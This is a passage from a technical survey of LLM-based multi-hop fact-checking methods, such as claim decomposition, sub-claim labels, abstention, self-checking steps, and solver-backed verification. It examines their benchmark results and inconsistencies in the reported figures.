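*The Alignment Bottleneck*, by Akhter and four co-authors, tests how a claim's verdict changes when the answers to its sub-claims are right, wrong or missing. The researchers started with 1,972 rumors posted on Twitter during five breaking news events and kept the 399 that were long enough to contain several facts. GPT-3.5 split these claims into sub-claims, and people then checked that each one made sense on its own and contained something worth checking. The result was 1,169 sub-claims, about three per claim.

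Three doctoral students labeled every sub-claim as true, false or unverified and marked the sentences that justified the label, using only news articles published within two days of the event. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.81 on the 300 sub-claims that all three labeled. Whole claims could also be labeled unverified, but the team excluded those and had the model choose between true and false.

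Qwen3-14B gave every verdict in a single call. It never ran a Boolean formula. The prompt contained the claim and one of several combinations of evidence, sub-claims and labels:

| What the prompt contains | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Claim and all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with true labels, all the evidence repeated after each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with true labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
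| Sub-claims without labels, all the evidence repeated after each | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

With true labels and separate evidence for each sub-claim, splitting raised macro-F1 by 0.0625, a statistically significant gain. It corrected about two verdicts for every one it made wrong. With true labels and the same evidence repeated for each sub-claim, the gain was only 0.023 and could have been due to chance. From this contrast, the team concluded that splitting helps only when evidence is selected for each part.

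Without labels, however, Qwen3-14B scored lower when each sub-claim came with its own evidence than when it received no sub-claims or when the evidence was repeated. The gain therefore came from the evidence and the right answers together. A model given the right sentence for each sub-claim should be able to find the answer itself, but Qwen3-14B evidently could not use the sentences well, perhaps because the short excerpts lacked the context of the full articles.

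Even when a person supplied the right answer for every part, macro-F1 was only 0.627. One reason is that a claim's label doesn't always follow from the labels of its parts. An early report of the 2015 Germanwings crash in the French Alps put the number of people on board at 148. The plane carried 150, so that sub-claim is false, but the annotators labeled the claim true because the rest was right and such early reports often get the count wrong. ProgramFC would join the parts with "and" and reject the claim, which would be an error in this dataset even though every step was answered correctly. The team instead prompted Qwen3-14B to weigh the sub-claims by importance.

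The team also tested two existing datasets that have no labels or evidence for sub-claims, so the prompt could only repeat all the evidence after each sub-claim. On 1,181 claims from MMM-Fact, a collection covering many subjects, macro-F1 fell by 0.0672, from 0.755 to 0.688. On 163 claims about COVID-19, it fell by 0.011, which could be chance. The same setup scored 0.017 higher than the undivided claim on the rumors, so the large drop doesn't generalize to every dataset. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the drop in balanced accuracy on MMM-Fact. The drop is 0.0521 in the text and 0.0377 in the table, but the two scores in the table differ by 0.0331.

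### Labels predicted by a model

A working system has to predict the labels of the sub-claims. The team tried two predictors, both of which read all the evidence for the claim. One was Qwen3-14B itself. The other was a graph neural network, a smaller model trained on links between tweets and news articles. They scored 0.569 and 0.458 in macro-F1 on the three labels, so both were often wrong. Qwen3-14B then received the predicted labels and gave the verdict:

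| Source of the sub-claim labels | Each with its own evidence | All the evidence repeated |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.627 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.596 ± 0.036 | 0.434 ± 0.044 |
| Graph neural network | 0.584 ± 0.120 | 0.442 ± 0.049 |

With separate evidence, wrong labels lowered the score by only 0.03 to 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale. With repeated evidence, balanced accuracy fell to about 0.44, which is worse than chance. A reader who sees the relevant sentence beside a wrong label can notice the conflict, but one who has to search many articles for each sub-claim probably relies on the label.

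Two features of the experiment make the contrast less certain. The rows with predicted labels come from a test split of about 78 claims, of which some 55 were labeled true or false, while the row with human labels covers the whole dataset. With 55 claims, the standard error of an accuracy score is about six points, so the drop from 0.627 to 0.596 is within sampling error, though the drop from 0.596 to 0.434 is probably real. The prompts also differed, because only the one with separate evidence included a warning not to trust the sub-claim labels blindly. If the team also used these prompts for the predicted labels, some of the protection may have come from the warning rather than the evidence.

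The result still matters for ProgramFC, whose `Predict` step has no evidence and so cannot correct a wrong value. When Qwen3-14B gave a definite label, it was correct on about 65 percent of the true and false sub-claims. Joining three such labels with "and" would accept only about 27 percent of true claims. If a model rereads the evidence before the verdict, the verdict no longer follows with certainty from the formula, but the model may catch a wrong step.

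### Leaving a check undecided

Every check in ProgramFC has to return true or false, even when the search has found nothing. A third value, "unknown", would let the checker abstain, and *TRUST Agents* (2026), a system for detecting fake news, includes one in its logic. When the parts of a claim are joined by "and", one false part makes the whole claim false even if other parts are unknown, but a true part and an unknown part leave it undecided. When they are joined by "or", one true part makes the claim true. The system can carry the uncertainty through to the final verdict, and when it can't parse the logical formula, it falls back on a majority vote over the parts.

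Whether abstaining helps depends on what the system does with an undecided check. Suppose again that a program has four checks, and that each is now right with probability 0.85, undecided with probability 0.10 and wrong with probability 0.05. Half of the earlier mistakes have thus become abstentions, and so have a few of the right answers. If the verdict must be "supported" or "not supported", the outcomes are:

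| Rule | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstaining, each check right 90 percent of the time | 0.656 | 0.073 | 0.792 |
| An undecided check counts as failed | 0.522 | 0.031 | 0.746 |
| An undecided check counts as passed | 0.815 | 0.129 | 0.843 |

Counting an undecided check as failed makes the lean toward rejection worse. GraphFC and VeGraph come close to this rule when they reject a claim because they can't identify a person or thing in it, and HOVER's merged "not supported" label encourages the same rule. Counting an undecided check as passed offsets the lean, but the program then accepts more false claims. The program could also return "undecided" for a claim whenever no check fails and at least one is undecided. In this example, it would then decide about 80 percent of the claims and get 87 percent of those right. This is the most useful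 option if a person can look at the rest, but a two-label test gives no credit for it.

*The Alignment Bottleneck* concludes that abstaining limits the damage from bad labels when each sub-claim has its own evidence. It bases this on the graph neural network, which labeled 35 percent of the sub-claims unverified, compared with 15.8 percent for Qwen3-14B.

The team's results give that conclusion little support. The more cautious model's labels led to a macro-F1 of 0.584 and a balanced accuracy of 0.596, compared with 0.596 and 0.643 for Qwen3-14B's labels. Its scores also varied over three times as much between runs (± 0.120 compared with ± 0.036). With repeated evidence, the setting where bad labels did the most harm, the two scored about the same, at 0.442 and 0.434. At best, the more cautious model did no worse despite labeling the sub-claims less accurately overall, which would mean that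 its abstentions were less harmful than mistakes. Even that is uncertain with 55 claims and this much variation.

The network's abstentions also replaced many more right answers than wrong ones. Among the sub-claims that are really true or false, it gave the right label to 42 percent and the opposite label to 25 percent, compared with 55 and 30 percent for Qwen3-14B. Abstaining is useful when a model withholds the answers it is most likely to get wrong, and the network doesn't appear to have done so. When it did answer true or false, it was right 62.5 percent of the time, slightly less often than Qwen3-14B at 64.6 percent.

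The network was especially poor at finding false sub-claims, which are what a verifier most needs to find. The published rates imply that the test set contained 51 of them. The network labeled 13 sub-claims false and was right about two, while Qwen3-14B labeled 58 false and was right about 16. But the paper also reports that only 8.7 percent of the test sub-claims are false, which would be about 21, so one set of figures must be wrong. Either way, a system that joined the network's labels with "and" and counted "unverified" as passed would miss nearly every false claim.

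The experiment wasn't a good test of abstention. Sub-claims could be left unverified, but Qwen3-14B still had to judge each full claim true or false. The team acknowledges that this mismatch may understate the value of well-judged uncertainty. A fair test would allow an undecided final verdict and compare two versions of the same model, one that abstains when its confidence is low and one that always answers.

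## Methods for catching or limiting errors

Leaving a check undecided keeps a guess out of the formula, but it doesn't correct a wrong answer. Some researchers try to prevent wrong answers by rewording the claim before splitting it, or by training a model to split it into pieces of a better size. Others re-check each step after it runs, or let the system change its plan when a result looks wrong. Nearly all of these methods add calls to a language model, so their success depends largely on how well a model finds mistakes, including its own.

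### Filling in the names before splitting

ProgramFC splits a claim first and looks up the missing names afterward. BiDeV reverses the order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *BiDeV*, use GPT-3.5 for the planning and the 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 for the reading, and take the claim through repeated rounds:

1. GPT-3.5 looks for something the claim leaves open and writes a question about it. This can be an unnamed person or thing, or a missing fact such as a birth date that a comparison needs.
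2. GPT-3.5 goes through the evidence and discards the paragraphs that don't bear on the question.
3. FLAN-T5 answers the question from the remaining paragraphs.
4. GPT-3.5 writes the answer into the claim.

After at most three rounds, GPT-3.5 splits the reworded claim into short statements, replacing pronouns with names and breaking comparisons into their parts. FLAN-T5 checks each statement against newly filtered evidence, and the claim passes only if every statement does.

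One test claim says that Charles Russell directed a 1994 superhero fantasy film, and that the host of the show VJ Logan won had a part in it. The answers to BiDeV's three questions were *The Mask*, then *America's Most Smartest Model*, then its host, Ben Stein. ProgramFC, with GPT-3.5 as its planner, began with the question of who directed the film, then checked whether Charles Russell directed a film called "Charles Russell". Its next question was who won "the show VJ Logan". FLAN-T5's answer was "True", so the last step checked whether "True" had a part in the film.

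BiDeV's final version of this claim still describes Ben Stein as the host of the show that VJ Logan won, and splitting the claim turns that description into two further checks. Programs that use a description only as a search term miss these checks. But the method depends on GPT-3.5 keeping the description, and the system that replaced "a 2017 American black comedy crime film" with *War Dogs* dropped its description.

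The table compares BiDeV with ProgramFC and with simpler versions of BiDeV. The first column gives the 2023 experiments' scores for FLAN-T5 judging the original claim in one call.

| Test | Original claim, one call | Reworded claim, one call | Reworded claim, plain split | Full BiDeV | ProgramFC with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOVER 2-hop, gold | 73.69 | 71.55 | 73.61 | 77.59 | 74.59 |
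| HOVER 3-hop, gold | 65.66 | 63.23 | 65.34 | 69.91 | 66.75 |
| HOVER 4-hop, gold | 58.08 | 63.36 | 65.57 | 70.63 | 65.00 |
| FEVEROUS-S, gold | 90.81 | 89.31 | 90.15 | 92.39 | 91.23 |
| HOVER 2-hop, open-book | 69.02 | 66.26 | 66.85 | 73.44 | 69.89 |
| HOVER 3-hop, open-book | 60.23 | 59.23 | 60.05 | 63.62 | 61.21 |
| HOVER 4-hop, open-book | 55.42 | 57.17 | 57.65 | 60.41 | 58.21 |
| FEVEROUS-S, open-book | 63.73 | 60.28 | 65.41 | 69.01 | 67.22 |

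BiDeV beat ProgramFC in all eight tests, by 1.2 to 5.6 points. Rewording the claim before a single call raised the score only for four-hop claims and lowered it in the other six tests. Splitting with attention to pronouns and comparisons gave the largest improvement, scoring 2.2 to 6.6 points higher than a plain split. But when Liu and colleagues removed one component at a time, removing the question-asking step lowered scores most. Rewording probably helps mainly by giving the split statements that name their subjects.

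The evidence filter helps when the search returns a lot of text. As Liu and colleagues increased the number of retrieved documents, ProgramFC's score rose and then fell, while BiDeV's kept rising. The filter can only remove text, so it doesn't help when the search misses the right article.

BiDeV also never revises an answer. If FLAN-T5 names Amy Adams as the director of *Arrival*, a later check may expose the mistake, but the system can then only reject the claim. The rounds also add many calls. Three rounds of four calls, one call to split the claim, and two calls for each of four statements total 21 calls.

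### Learning how finely to split

Lu and colleagues trained a small network to split claims in a way that suits the checking model. The network starts with the whole claim and picks one piece at a time. If it decides to split a piece, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model divides the piece in two. The network works through the larger pieces first and stops when it has decided to leave every piece as it is.

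The training method is reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely if they earn a high reward. Here the reward is the change in the checking model's confidence:

reward = average confidence in the new pieces − confidence in the old piece

No human has to label the new pieces, which makes the method inexpensive, but the reward does not depend on whether the model's judgments are correct. If a model gives a false statement a 95 percent chance of being true, its confidence is 0.90 (0.95 − 0.05), and the network receives the same reward as it would for an equally confident correct judgment.

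The average accuracy gain of 0.12 came only from statements written by Perplexity's chatbot. On ChatGPT's statements, confidence rose but accuracy did not. When ChatGPT's statements contained four facts and were checked with retrieved evidence, the learned rule had an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 for the four fixed prompts. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the checking model, which they consider too weak for ChatGPT's more complex statements.

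Magomere and colleagues re-ran the method and found that it hardly split its inputs, producing 1.66 statements per input on average. On long answers from Microsoft's chatbot, it accepted 94 percent of the supported answers and caught only 8 percent of the unsupported ones. A single false sentence is easy to miss when a model judges several paragraphs at once. The paper reports a macro-F1 of 67.60 for the method on these answers, higher than the 59.21 for its own system. The 67.60 can't be a macro average, because a system that catches 8 percent of one class can't have a macro-F1 above about 57. Both figures match the F1 of the supported class alone, so balanced accuracy is the safer measure in this paper.

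Magomere and colleagues' own system, Distill and Align, trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to split each sentence into sub-claims in one call. The model first finds the checkable part of the sentence and rewrites it so it makes sense alone. It then lists the relations the split must preserve, such as cause, time order and negation, and finally writes the sub-claims. It learned this format from about 13,700 examples written by a 405-billion-parameter model.

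Reinforcement learning then refines the splits with a method called GRPO. For each sentence, the model writes several splits, and training favors those that score above the group's average. The score has three parts of equal weight:

- whether the output has the right format,
- whether the checking model reaches the right verdict from the sub-claims,
- whether a larger model, acting as judge, finds the sub-claims complete, specific and free of additions.

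The second part is 1 − (p − y)², where p is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the sub-claims are supported, and y is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Because y is the real label, a confident mistake loses almost the whole reward.

The trained model's balanced accuracy, averaged over six tests, was 71.4 percent. The same model and prompt without the training scored 68.5 percent, Lu and colleagues' method scored 64.7 percent, and the 405-billion-parameter model with the same prompt scored 70.5 percent. When the reward included only format and verdict, the model learned to split less, as Lu and colleagues' network had. This version did better than the untrained model on the kind of text it had trained on, but worse on FELM, a set of ChatGPT answers from other domains. Even the full system scored 1.3 points below the untrained model on FELM.

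With a different checking model, the trained splitter had higher balanced accuracy than the untrained one in only four of the six tests, so part of the gain is specific to the checking model it was trained with.

None of the six tests contains multi-hop claims, and the method would probably help little with them. It makes each statement self-contained using only the question and the surrounding sentences, so it would leave "the director of *Interstellar*" unchanged, and a system checking the statement would still have to identify Christopher Nolan.

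Bu and colleagues studied how accuracy on multi-hop claims varies with the length of the reasoning chain. They had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model list the facts it took from the evidence and the conclusions it drew from them, and counted both. On EX-FEVER, accuracy rose with chain length up to a point and then fell quickly. Accuracy on two-hop claims was highest with short chains, while claims with more hops had lower accuracy when the chain was too short. Accuracy was also higher when a chain contained more facts relative to conclusions. These are correlations, and a model may write a longer chain because the claim is hard, so shortening the chain would not necessarily correct the verdict.

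SCM-GRPO trains an 8-billion-parameter model to keep its reasoning chains at a good length. A larger model wrote 10,539 example chains, and the team discarded the 96 that ended in the wrong label. No system comes near that 99% success rate on the test claims, so the larger model may have seen the labels, or the team may have filtered the chains earlier. The filter checks only the final label, so a chain that reaches the right verdict through a wrong step stays in the training data, as spurious programs did in the 2019 table-checking work.

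GRPO training then rewards a correct verdict, more facts than conclusions, and a length within the range typical of the example chains. On one test set, this raised accuracy from 73.3 percent after ordinary training to 75.4 percent. Without the length reward, accuracy fell to 64.3 percent. Bu and colleagues report that training broke down in that run, so the drop is as much evidence of unstable training as of the value of a good length.

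Removing the reward for a surplus of facts lowered accuracy from 75.44 to 74.27 percent. All five accuracies in that comparison match, to the last printed digit, a whole number of correct verdicts out of 171, so the test set probably had only 171 claims. If so, the drop amounts to two correct verdicts.

### Checking each step after it runs

Splitting a claim into better steps doesn't stop a model from answering a step wrongly. ReflectFact, by Zhao and colleagues, checks each step's result as it goes. It finds an unnamed entity, looks it up, and writes the name into the claim. Then it turns the claim into simple questions, answers them from the gold evidence, and reaches a verdict from the answers. GPT-4o-mini performs all of these steps and also checks the results.

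The first check applies to steps that read evidence. It is meant to catch a model that answers from memory when it should be reading:

1. The model answers the question with the evidence in front of it.
2. It answers the same question again without the evidence.
3. If the two answers match, the first may have come from memory, so the model has to answer once more and quote the passage that supports its answer.

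The claim about the documentary's host dates the documentary to 2012, but it first aired in 2007. If the model gave the wrong year from memory despite the evidence, the two answers would match, and requiring it to quote the passage would probably lead it to answer "2007".

But when the model's answer from the evidence matches its answer from memory, the model is more often right. GPT-4o-mini almost certainly knows who directed *Interstellar*, so the check would ask it to confirm a correct answer. If the model misread the evidence and answered "Matthew McConaughey", its answer from memory would still be Christopher Nolan. The two answers would differ, and the system would accept the wrong one without further checking.

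The second check covers steps in which the model transforms or combines text, such as writing a name into the claim or drawing the final conclusion. The model receives the step's input and output, along with a reminder that the task is fact-checking and that it must report any error. If it reports one, it uses that report to redo the step. In the *War Dogs* example, it would have to notice that the year 2017 had disappeared from the claim.

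Zhao and colleagues removed each check in turn and measured macro-F1:

| Version | HOVER 2-hop | HOVER 3-hop | HOVER 4-hop | EX-FEVER 2-hop | EX-FEVER 3-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 83.33 | 76.91 | 73.74 | 86.68 | 80.55 |
| No quoted re-answer | 82.69 | 76.02 | 72.57 | 84.21 | 77.84 |
| No re-examination of reasoning | 80.68 | 73.77 | 69.98 | 84.04 | 76.68 |

Re-examining the reasoning added 2.6 to 3.9 points, and on HOVER the gain grew with the number of hops. The quoted re-answer added about one point or less on HOVER and about 2.5 on EX-FEVER. Its 1.2-point gain on HOVER's 1,039 four-hop claims could be chance, but it helped in all five groups. No version ran with both checks removed, so the two gains can't simply be added.

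Most of the remaining errors were of the kind the first check is supposed to catch. Zhao and colleagues sampled 40 errors and classed 82.5 percent as factual hallucinations, 10 percent as logical mistakes and 7.5 percent as omissions. Their text also links these percentages to the three stages of the system. If the percentages refer to stages, 33 errors arose while the system was splitting the claim and answering the questions, and about 24 of those were hallucinations. On either reading, at least 60 percent of the sampled errors were hallucinations, even though the right documents were in the prompt.

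The checks roughly double the number of calls. The *Interstellar* claim would need about 15 to 19 calls, and more if a step failed its check.

### Changing the plan after a result

A check on a single step can't help if the plan is wrong. When ProgramFC generated a question about whether "True" had a part in a film, the sensible response was to replace the question, but a finished program can't do that.

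*From Verdict to Process* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes ProFact, a system that partly adapts to the evidence it finds. One model writes up to five questions about the claim, searches for evidence on each in turn, and then gives a verdict. For each question, it can read the results and search again with different words before it answers. It keeps earlier questions and answers but discards the documents behind them. If the first question is who directed *Interstellar* and the second is where the director was born, the model can put Nolan's name into the second search. But it can't add a question or replace one that turns out to be useless, because it writes the whole list before the first search.

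Yang and colleagues train the model with GRPO on entire runs, eight per claim. A reward based only on the verdict would not show which part of a run went wrong, so they also reward two earlier stages. They use METEOR, a measure of word overlap, to compare the model's questions, and later its question-and-answer pairs, with those that human fact-checkers wrote for the same claim.

The test used 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims with four possible labels. AVeriTeC's official score counts a verdict as correct only if the model's questions and answers also match the human ones closely enough. The table gives accuracy first and the official score second. HerO, the strongest baseline overall, uses hypothetical fact-checking articles to help it search.

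| Model | HerO | ProFact, verdict reward only | ProFact, all rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.0 / 43.4 | 64.6 / 34.4 | 68.8 / 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.8 / 42.8 | 62.8 / 31.0 | 70.2 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.2 / 43.6 | 66.0 / 39.0 | 69.6 / 46.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2 / 44.4 | 64.2 / 35.4 | 70.3 / 46.4 |

The two extra rewards raised the official score by 7 to 17 points but accuracy by only 4 to 7. Some of the larger gain must come from learning to phrase questions the way the human fact-checkers did, since training rewarded the same kind of match that the score requires. The accuracy lead over HerO is 1.1 to 2.4 points on three of the four models. With 500 claims, the standard error is about two points, so only the fourth and smallest model shows a clear lead.

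ProFact also uses little compute for a multi-step system. On the 3-billion-parameter model, it took 7 seconds and about 15,000 input tokens per claim, compared with 16 seconds and 110,000 tokens for InFact, a fixed six-stage pipeline.

Other systems choose each question after seeing the previous answer. BiDeV does so for up to three rounds, and VeGraph also rewrites questions that fail. Bu and colleagues list two more: QACheck, which asks and answers one intermediate question at a time, and Search-o1, which alternates between searching and reasoning. With GPT-3.5, these two averaged 66.3 and 67.2 percent accuracy, respectively, across HOVER and EX-FEVER, compared with 61.8 percent for ProgramFC and 69.6 percent for direct prompting. Each method ran in its original setup, so the scores suggest, but don't prove, that flexible plans beat fixed ones. A proper test would give one model the same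 tools in two conditions and let it change its plan in only one.

Such a system would still need to recognize a bad result, which is easy when a search finds nothing but not when it returns a plausible wrong name like Connie Britton's.

### Whether a model can find its own mistakes

Zhao and colleagues justify their second check by saying that language models are usually better at verifying than at generating. The direct evidence on this is mostly discouraging. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning by Google's PaLM 2 on five simple tasks, such as sorting words and tracking objects as people swap them. People marked the first mistake in each piece for four of the tasks and agreed almost perfectly, while a program did most of the marking for the fifth, matching brackets.

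GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the mistake in a chain of reasoning, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9 percent of cases when it judged one step at a time. When it read the whole chain at once, it was right in 39.8 percent. When it wrote out its reasoning about each step, its accuracy varied widely by task, with 91 percent on the swapped-objects task and 10 percent on logical deduction. Methods that made more calls to the model also raised more false alarms on reasoning that contained no mistake.

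The models were much better at correcting a mistake once someone had told them where it was. Tyen and colleagues had PaLM 2 rewrite the wrong step and continue from there. On the swapped objects, this corrected 44 percent of the wrong answers and spoiled 7 percent of the right ones. Whether that is a net gain depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If *a* is the original accuracy, *g* the share of wrong answers corrected and *l* the share of right answers spoiled, then

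new accuracy = a(1 − l) + (1 − a)g

and the correction helps only when a < g / (g + l). For the swapped objects, that limit is 87 percent. A model that starts at 50 percent improves to 68.6, but one that starts at 99 percent drops to 92.8. On word sorting, the limit is 68 percent. Those figures assume that the location is always right. For most tasks, the corrections outnumbered the spoiled answers only when the location was right at least 60 to 70 percent of the time, which was more than GPT-4 managed overall.

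Models trained to reason at length did no better on a later test. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on 1,236 long solutions by three such models, mostly to problems in mathematics, programming and science, in which graduates had marked the errors. The best checker, GPT-4 Turbo, found the faulty sections with an F1 of 40.8 percent. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, did worse than the small GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36 percent lower on its own solutions than on those of the other models. About two thirds of the many passages in which a model reconsidered its own work did not lead to the right answer.

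These models are all well behind the best models of late 2026, which probably find far more errors in word sorting and arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1's weakness at checking its own work may be harder to remove, because a model that gets a fact wrong will tend to get it wrong again when it checks. The hallucinations that remain in ReflectFact fit that explanation.

ReflectFact still gains from re-examining its reasoning, and the mistake-finding results suggest why. It checks one short step at a time with the input beside it, which is closer to the step-by-step method that worked best for GPT-4 than to reading a long solution. A mediocre checker could also produce a gain of about this size. Suppose a program joins four checks that are each right 80 percent of the time, roughly what ProgramFC's scores imply. A second look flags 40 percent of the wrong answers and 5 percent of the right ones, and the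 replacement answers are right half the time. The accuracy of each check then rises to 82 percent, and that of the verdict on a balanced set rises from 65.4 to 67.6 percent. False alarms matter a lot because most of the original answers are right. If the second look flags 20 percent of the right answers instead, accuracy falls to 76 percent for each check and 61.4 percent for the verdict.

A simple change would be to have a different model do the checking, since He et al. found that models generally judge other models' work better than their own. ReflectFact uses GPT-4o-mini both to do the work and to check it. BiDeV uses two models, but neither reviews the other's answers.

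Errors in the form of sub-claims can be caught without a language model. *CREDENCE* uses grammar software to check each sub-claim, splits any that contains two assertions at the conjunction, adds missing names and dates, and deletes near-duplicates. The paper proves that, with a perfect parser, this procedure always terminates and never increases the number of places that still need splitting. With Qwen3-8B on 100 compound sentences, the share of sub-claims containing two assertions fell from 8.7 to 4.0 percent.

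When a model repairs its own split of a sentence, it can introduce new compound claims. For example, when asked to improve "The bridge collapsed", it might add that the road was blocked. Self-repair left more compound claims than before in about 4 percent of calls. Rules can also do damage by cutting up sentences that a strong model has already split well, so *CREDENCE* leaves a split alone if it passes all the checks.

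Similar rules could catch some faulty reasoning programs before they run. In the program about the founders of Morningwood, one step finds the co-founder's name, but no later step uses it. Software can detect an unused variable without calling a model. It could also flag a `Verify` step that begins with "This album". But no rule of this kind would catch the lost link in the program about David Bowie's secret album, because that program's sentences are well formed and contain every name.

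## What a program's record explains and guarantees

A reasoning program is a written record of the check, so software can search it for an unused variable. Pan and colleagues consider this openness one of ProgramFC's main advantages and say that programs explain a verdict clearly and help people debug it. But "explanation" can mean a record of the steps the system took, a reason that persuades a reader, or a guarantee that the verdict follows from the evidence. ProgramFC produces the record, but Pan and colleagues didn't test whether it persuades or helps readers, and the guarantee covers only the last step.

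### Finding and replacing a faulty step

Suppose ProgramFC rejects the true claim that James Cameron and the director of *Arrival* were both born in Canada, and its record contains the line `answer_1` = "Amy Adams". Someone who knows that Adams only starred in the film can replace her name with "Denis Villeneuve", then rerun the check on his birthplace and the final formula without repeating the check on Cameron. If direct prompting had rejected the claim, there would be no intermediate answer to correct.

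The record also let annotators distinguish faults in the program from wrong answers, and so sort the 300 failures by cause. In the program about Emery, the ghost town near the Ohio Turnpike, Pan and colleagues corrected only one of the eight lines.

The record doesn't explain why a module answered as it did, because FLAN-T5 returns only a name, or true or false. A log of the search results would show what the model could have read, but not which sentence it relied on or whether it answered from memory instead. The quoted passage that ReflectFact sometimes requires would supply part of the missing explanation.

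The record also does not establish whether the program is equivalent to the claim. A reader has to compare the two, and this is harder than it looks, since only one of the six published corrections is clearly equivalent to its claim. Because ProgramFC takes a vote among several programs, a reader may have to compare five programs with the claim for one verdict.

### The same verdict in prose

A chain-of-thought explanation of the *Interstellar* verdict might read, "Christopher Nolan directed *Interstellar*. He was born in London, so the claim is false." The program's record contains Nolan's name and `fact_2 = false` but not his birthplace, so a reader who doubts the check has to look it up.

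A program's verdict can't contradict its recorded steps, because the interpreter computes the verdict from them. A model that writes out its reasoning in prose can still end with a verdict that contradicts it. In the Labor Day example, the model reasoned that the evidence refuted the claim and then answered "supported". The prose may also be plausible but have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

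Kekatos and colleagues describe a stricter system, ProoFVer, which turns the evidence into the claim through a series of small changes in wording. It labels each change with a logical relation and computes the verdict from the labels alone. They call its explanation faithful by construction, and report that it beat the next best model by 13.2 points on deliberately altered test cases. ProgramFC is faithful in this sense only down to its individual steps. Its verdict depends only on the stored values, but each value comes from a model that outputs no explanation.

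### A warrant that others can check

Guarantees are central to the survey by Kekatos and colleagues, which covers 121 works on formal methods, such as logic and automated proof, and related material. They argue that fact-checking systems should supply a warrant, a statement (separate from the verdict) of what the system guarantees and on what grounds. Without one, a system's confident mistakes look the same as its correct answers. Their test for a formal method is whether an independent tool could check its output. A logical derivation passes because other software can replay it, but a map of the words a model attended to does not.

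ProgramFC passes this test for only one of the links between a claim and its verdict:

| Link | What would guarantee it | What ProgramFC relies on |
|---|---|---|
| From the claim to the program | A proof that the two are equivalent | The planner's judgment |
| From the evidence to each answer | A derivation of the answer from the text | FLAN-T5's judgment |
| From the answers to the verdict | Evaluation of the formula | Exact computation that anyone can repeat |

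The survey identified no accepted criterion for when splitting a claim into the steps of a program preserves its truth. The definition of an equivalent program states the goal, but applying it requires knowing exactly what the English sentence asserts. For one of the survey's examples, the claim that unemployment fell by 10 percent in Cyprus during 2025, a checker has to settle which population, period, measure and data revision the claim refers to. The measure matters because a drop in the rate from 5.0 to 4.5 percent is a fall of 10 percent but only half a percentage point.

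Kekatos and colleagues suggest starting with natural logic, which reasons directly over the words of a sentence, using rules for when a change of wording preserves truth. If someone produced a bluegrass album, they produced an album, but if they didn't produce a bluegrass album, they may still have produced another kind. A criterion for splitting could build on such rules, and researchers could then test existing systems against it. The negative finding is limited because the team followed citations from a starting set instead of screening a complete list, and stopped at the end of August 2026.

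Exact computation after a bad translation can make matters worse by producing what the survey calls a "confidently wrong certificate", a valid derivation that answers a different question. People may trust it more than a bare prediction because its logic is sound. The survey found a study that measured this problem in legal reasoning, but none that did so for fact-checking.

For the link from evidence to answers, the survey proposes a condition written as

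E_used ⊨ J

which means that the evidence the system actually used must entail the justification it publishes. ProoFVer and one other system meet the condition by design for restricted kinds of claim, but the survey found no general way to check it. The test sets give developers little reason to try. According to the survey, none of the standard ones, HOVER and FEVEROUS included, supplies correct derivations to compare against, so the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the verdict goes unscored.

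Chan and others object that even a sound verdict can mislead, and the survey accepts this as a limit. Readers infer more than a sentence literally states. For example, "He was under investigation and left the company" suggests that he left because of the investigation. Splitting the sentence into two statements keeps its literal claims but loses that suggestion, which may be the part that most needs checking.

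### Handing the check to a solver

Guarantees are easier to obtain for arithmetic. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) checks the numerical answers that language models give to questions about company accounts. Companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission tag their figures in XBRL, a machine-readable format that records what each number measures, its period and its unit. For the final check, the system uses Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of mathematical conditions can all hold at once.

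One question asks for Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025, with the total removed from the table. A language model proposes which figures to look up and how to combine them. Software then takes the figures from the tagged filing, and takes the formula from a source that doesn't depend on the answer, such as the calculation rules that the company itself filed. In millions of dollars, the conditions are:

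```
x₁ = 34,550            (research and development)
x₂ = 27,601            (selling, general and administrative)
v  = x₁ + x₂
|v − answer| ≤ 0.5     (rounding to the nearest million)
```

The correct total is 62,151. If a model answered 57,467, the figure for 2024, no values could meet all four conditions, and Z3 would identify which conditions conflict. When VeriFin can't establish a figure or a formula, it abstains.

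The main test has 600 questions, built from the filings of 28 companies. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, answered 92 of them wrongly. VeriFin accepted none of these wrong answers, while four other methods each accepted between 6 and 92. Kekatos and colleagues report that VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, but 600 is the total number of questions. The published counts for six answering models imply a total of 1,375 wrong answers on this test, and VeriFin rejected all of them.

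The test suits VeriFin because Hall and colleagues built the questions from the same filed calculation rules that VeriFin uses to check answers. The competing methods apparently read the filings as text, so some of the gap comes from better data rather than the solver. VeriFin also rejected 46 of Haiku's correct answers, about 9 percent of those it decided. In one case the solver made no error, but the conditions it received compared a correct 2025 figure with data for 2026.

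Such mistakes almost always lead to rejection, because a check built on the wrong year produces a different number, which is unlikely to fall within half a million dollars of a wrong answer unless both contain the same mistake. ProgramFC's true-or-false checks lack this protection.

Open text also lacks the tagged data and the filed formulas. No company or agency has labeled the sentence that gives Christopher Nolan's birthplace, so a language model has to find and read it. A solver could then combine the results of the two birthplace checks, but `Predict` already does that without error. Most HOVER claims have simple logic, and the hard parts are identifying people and things and reading the evidence.

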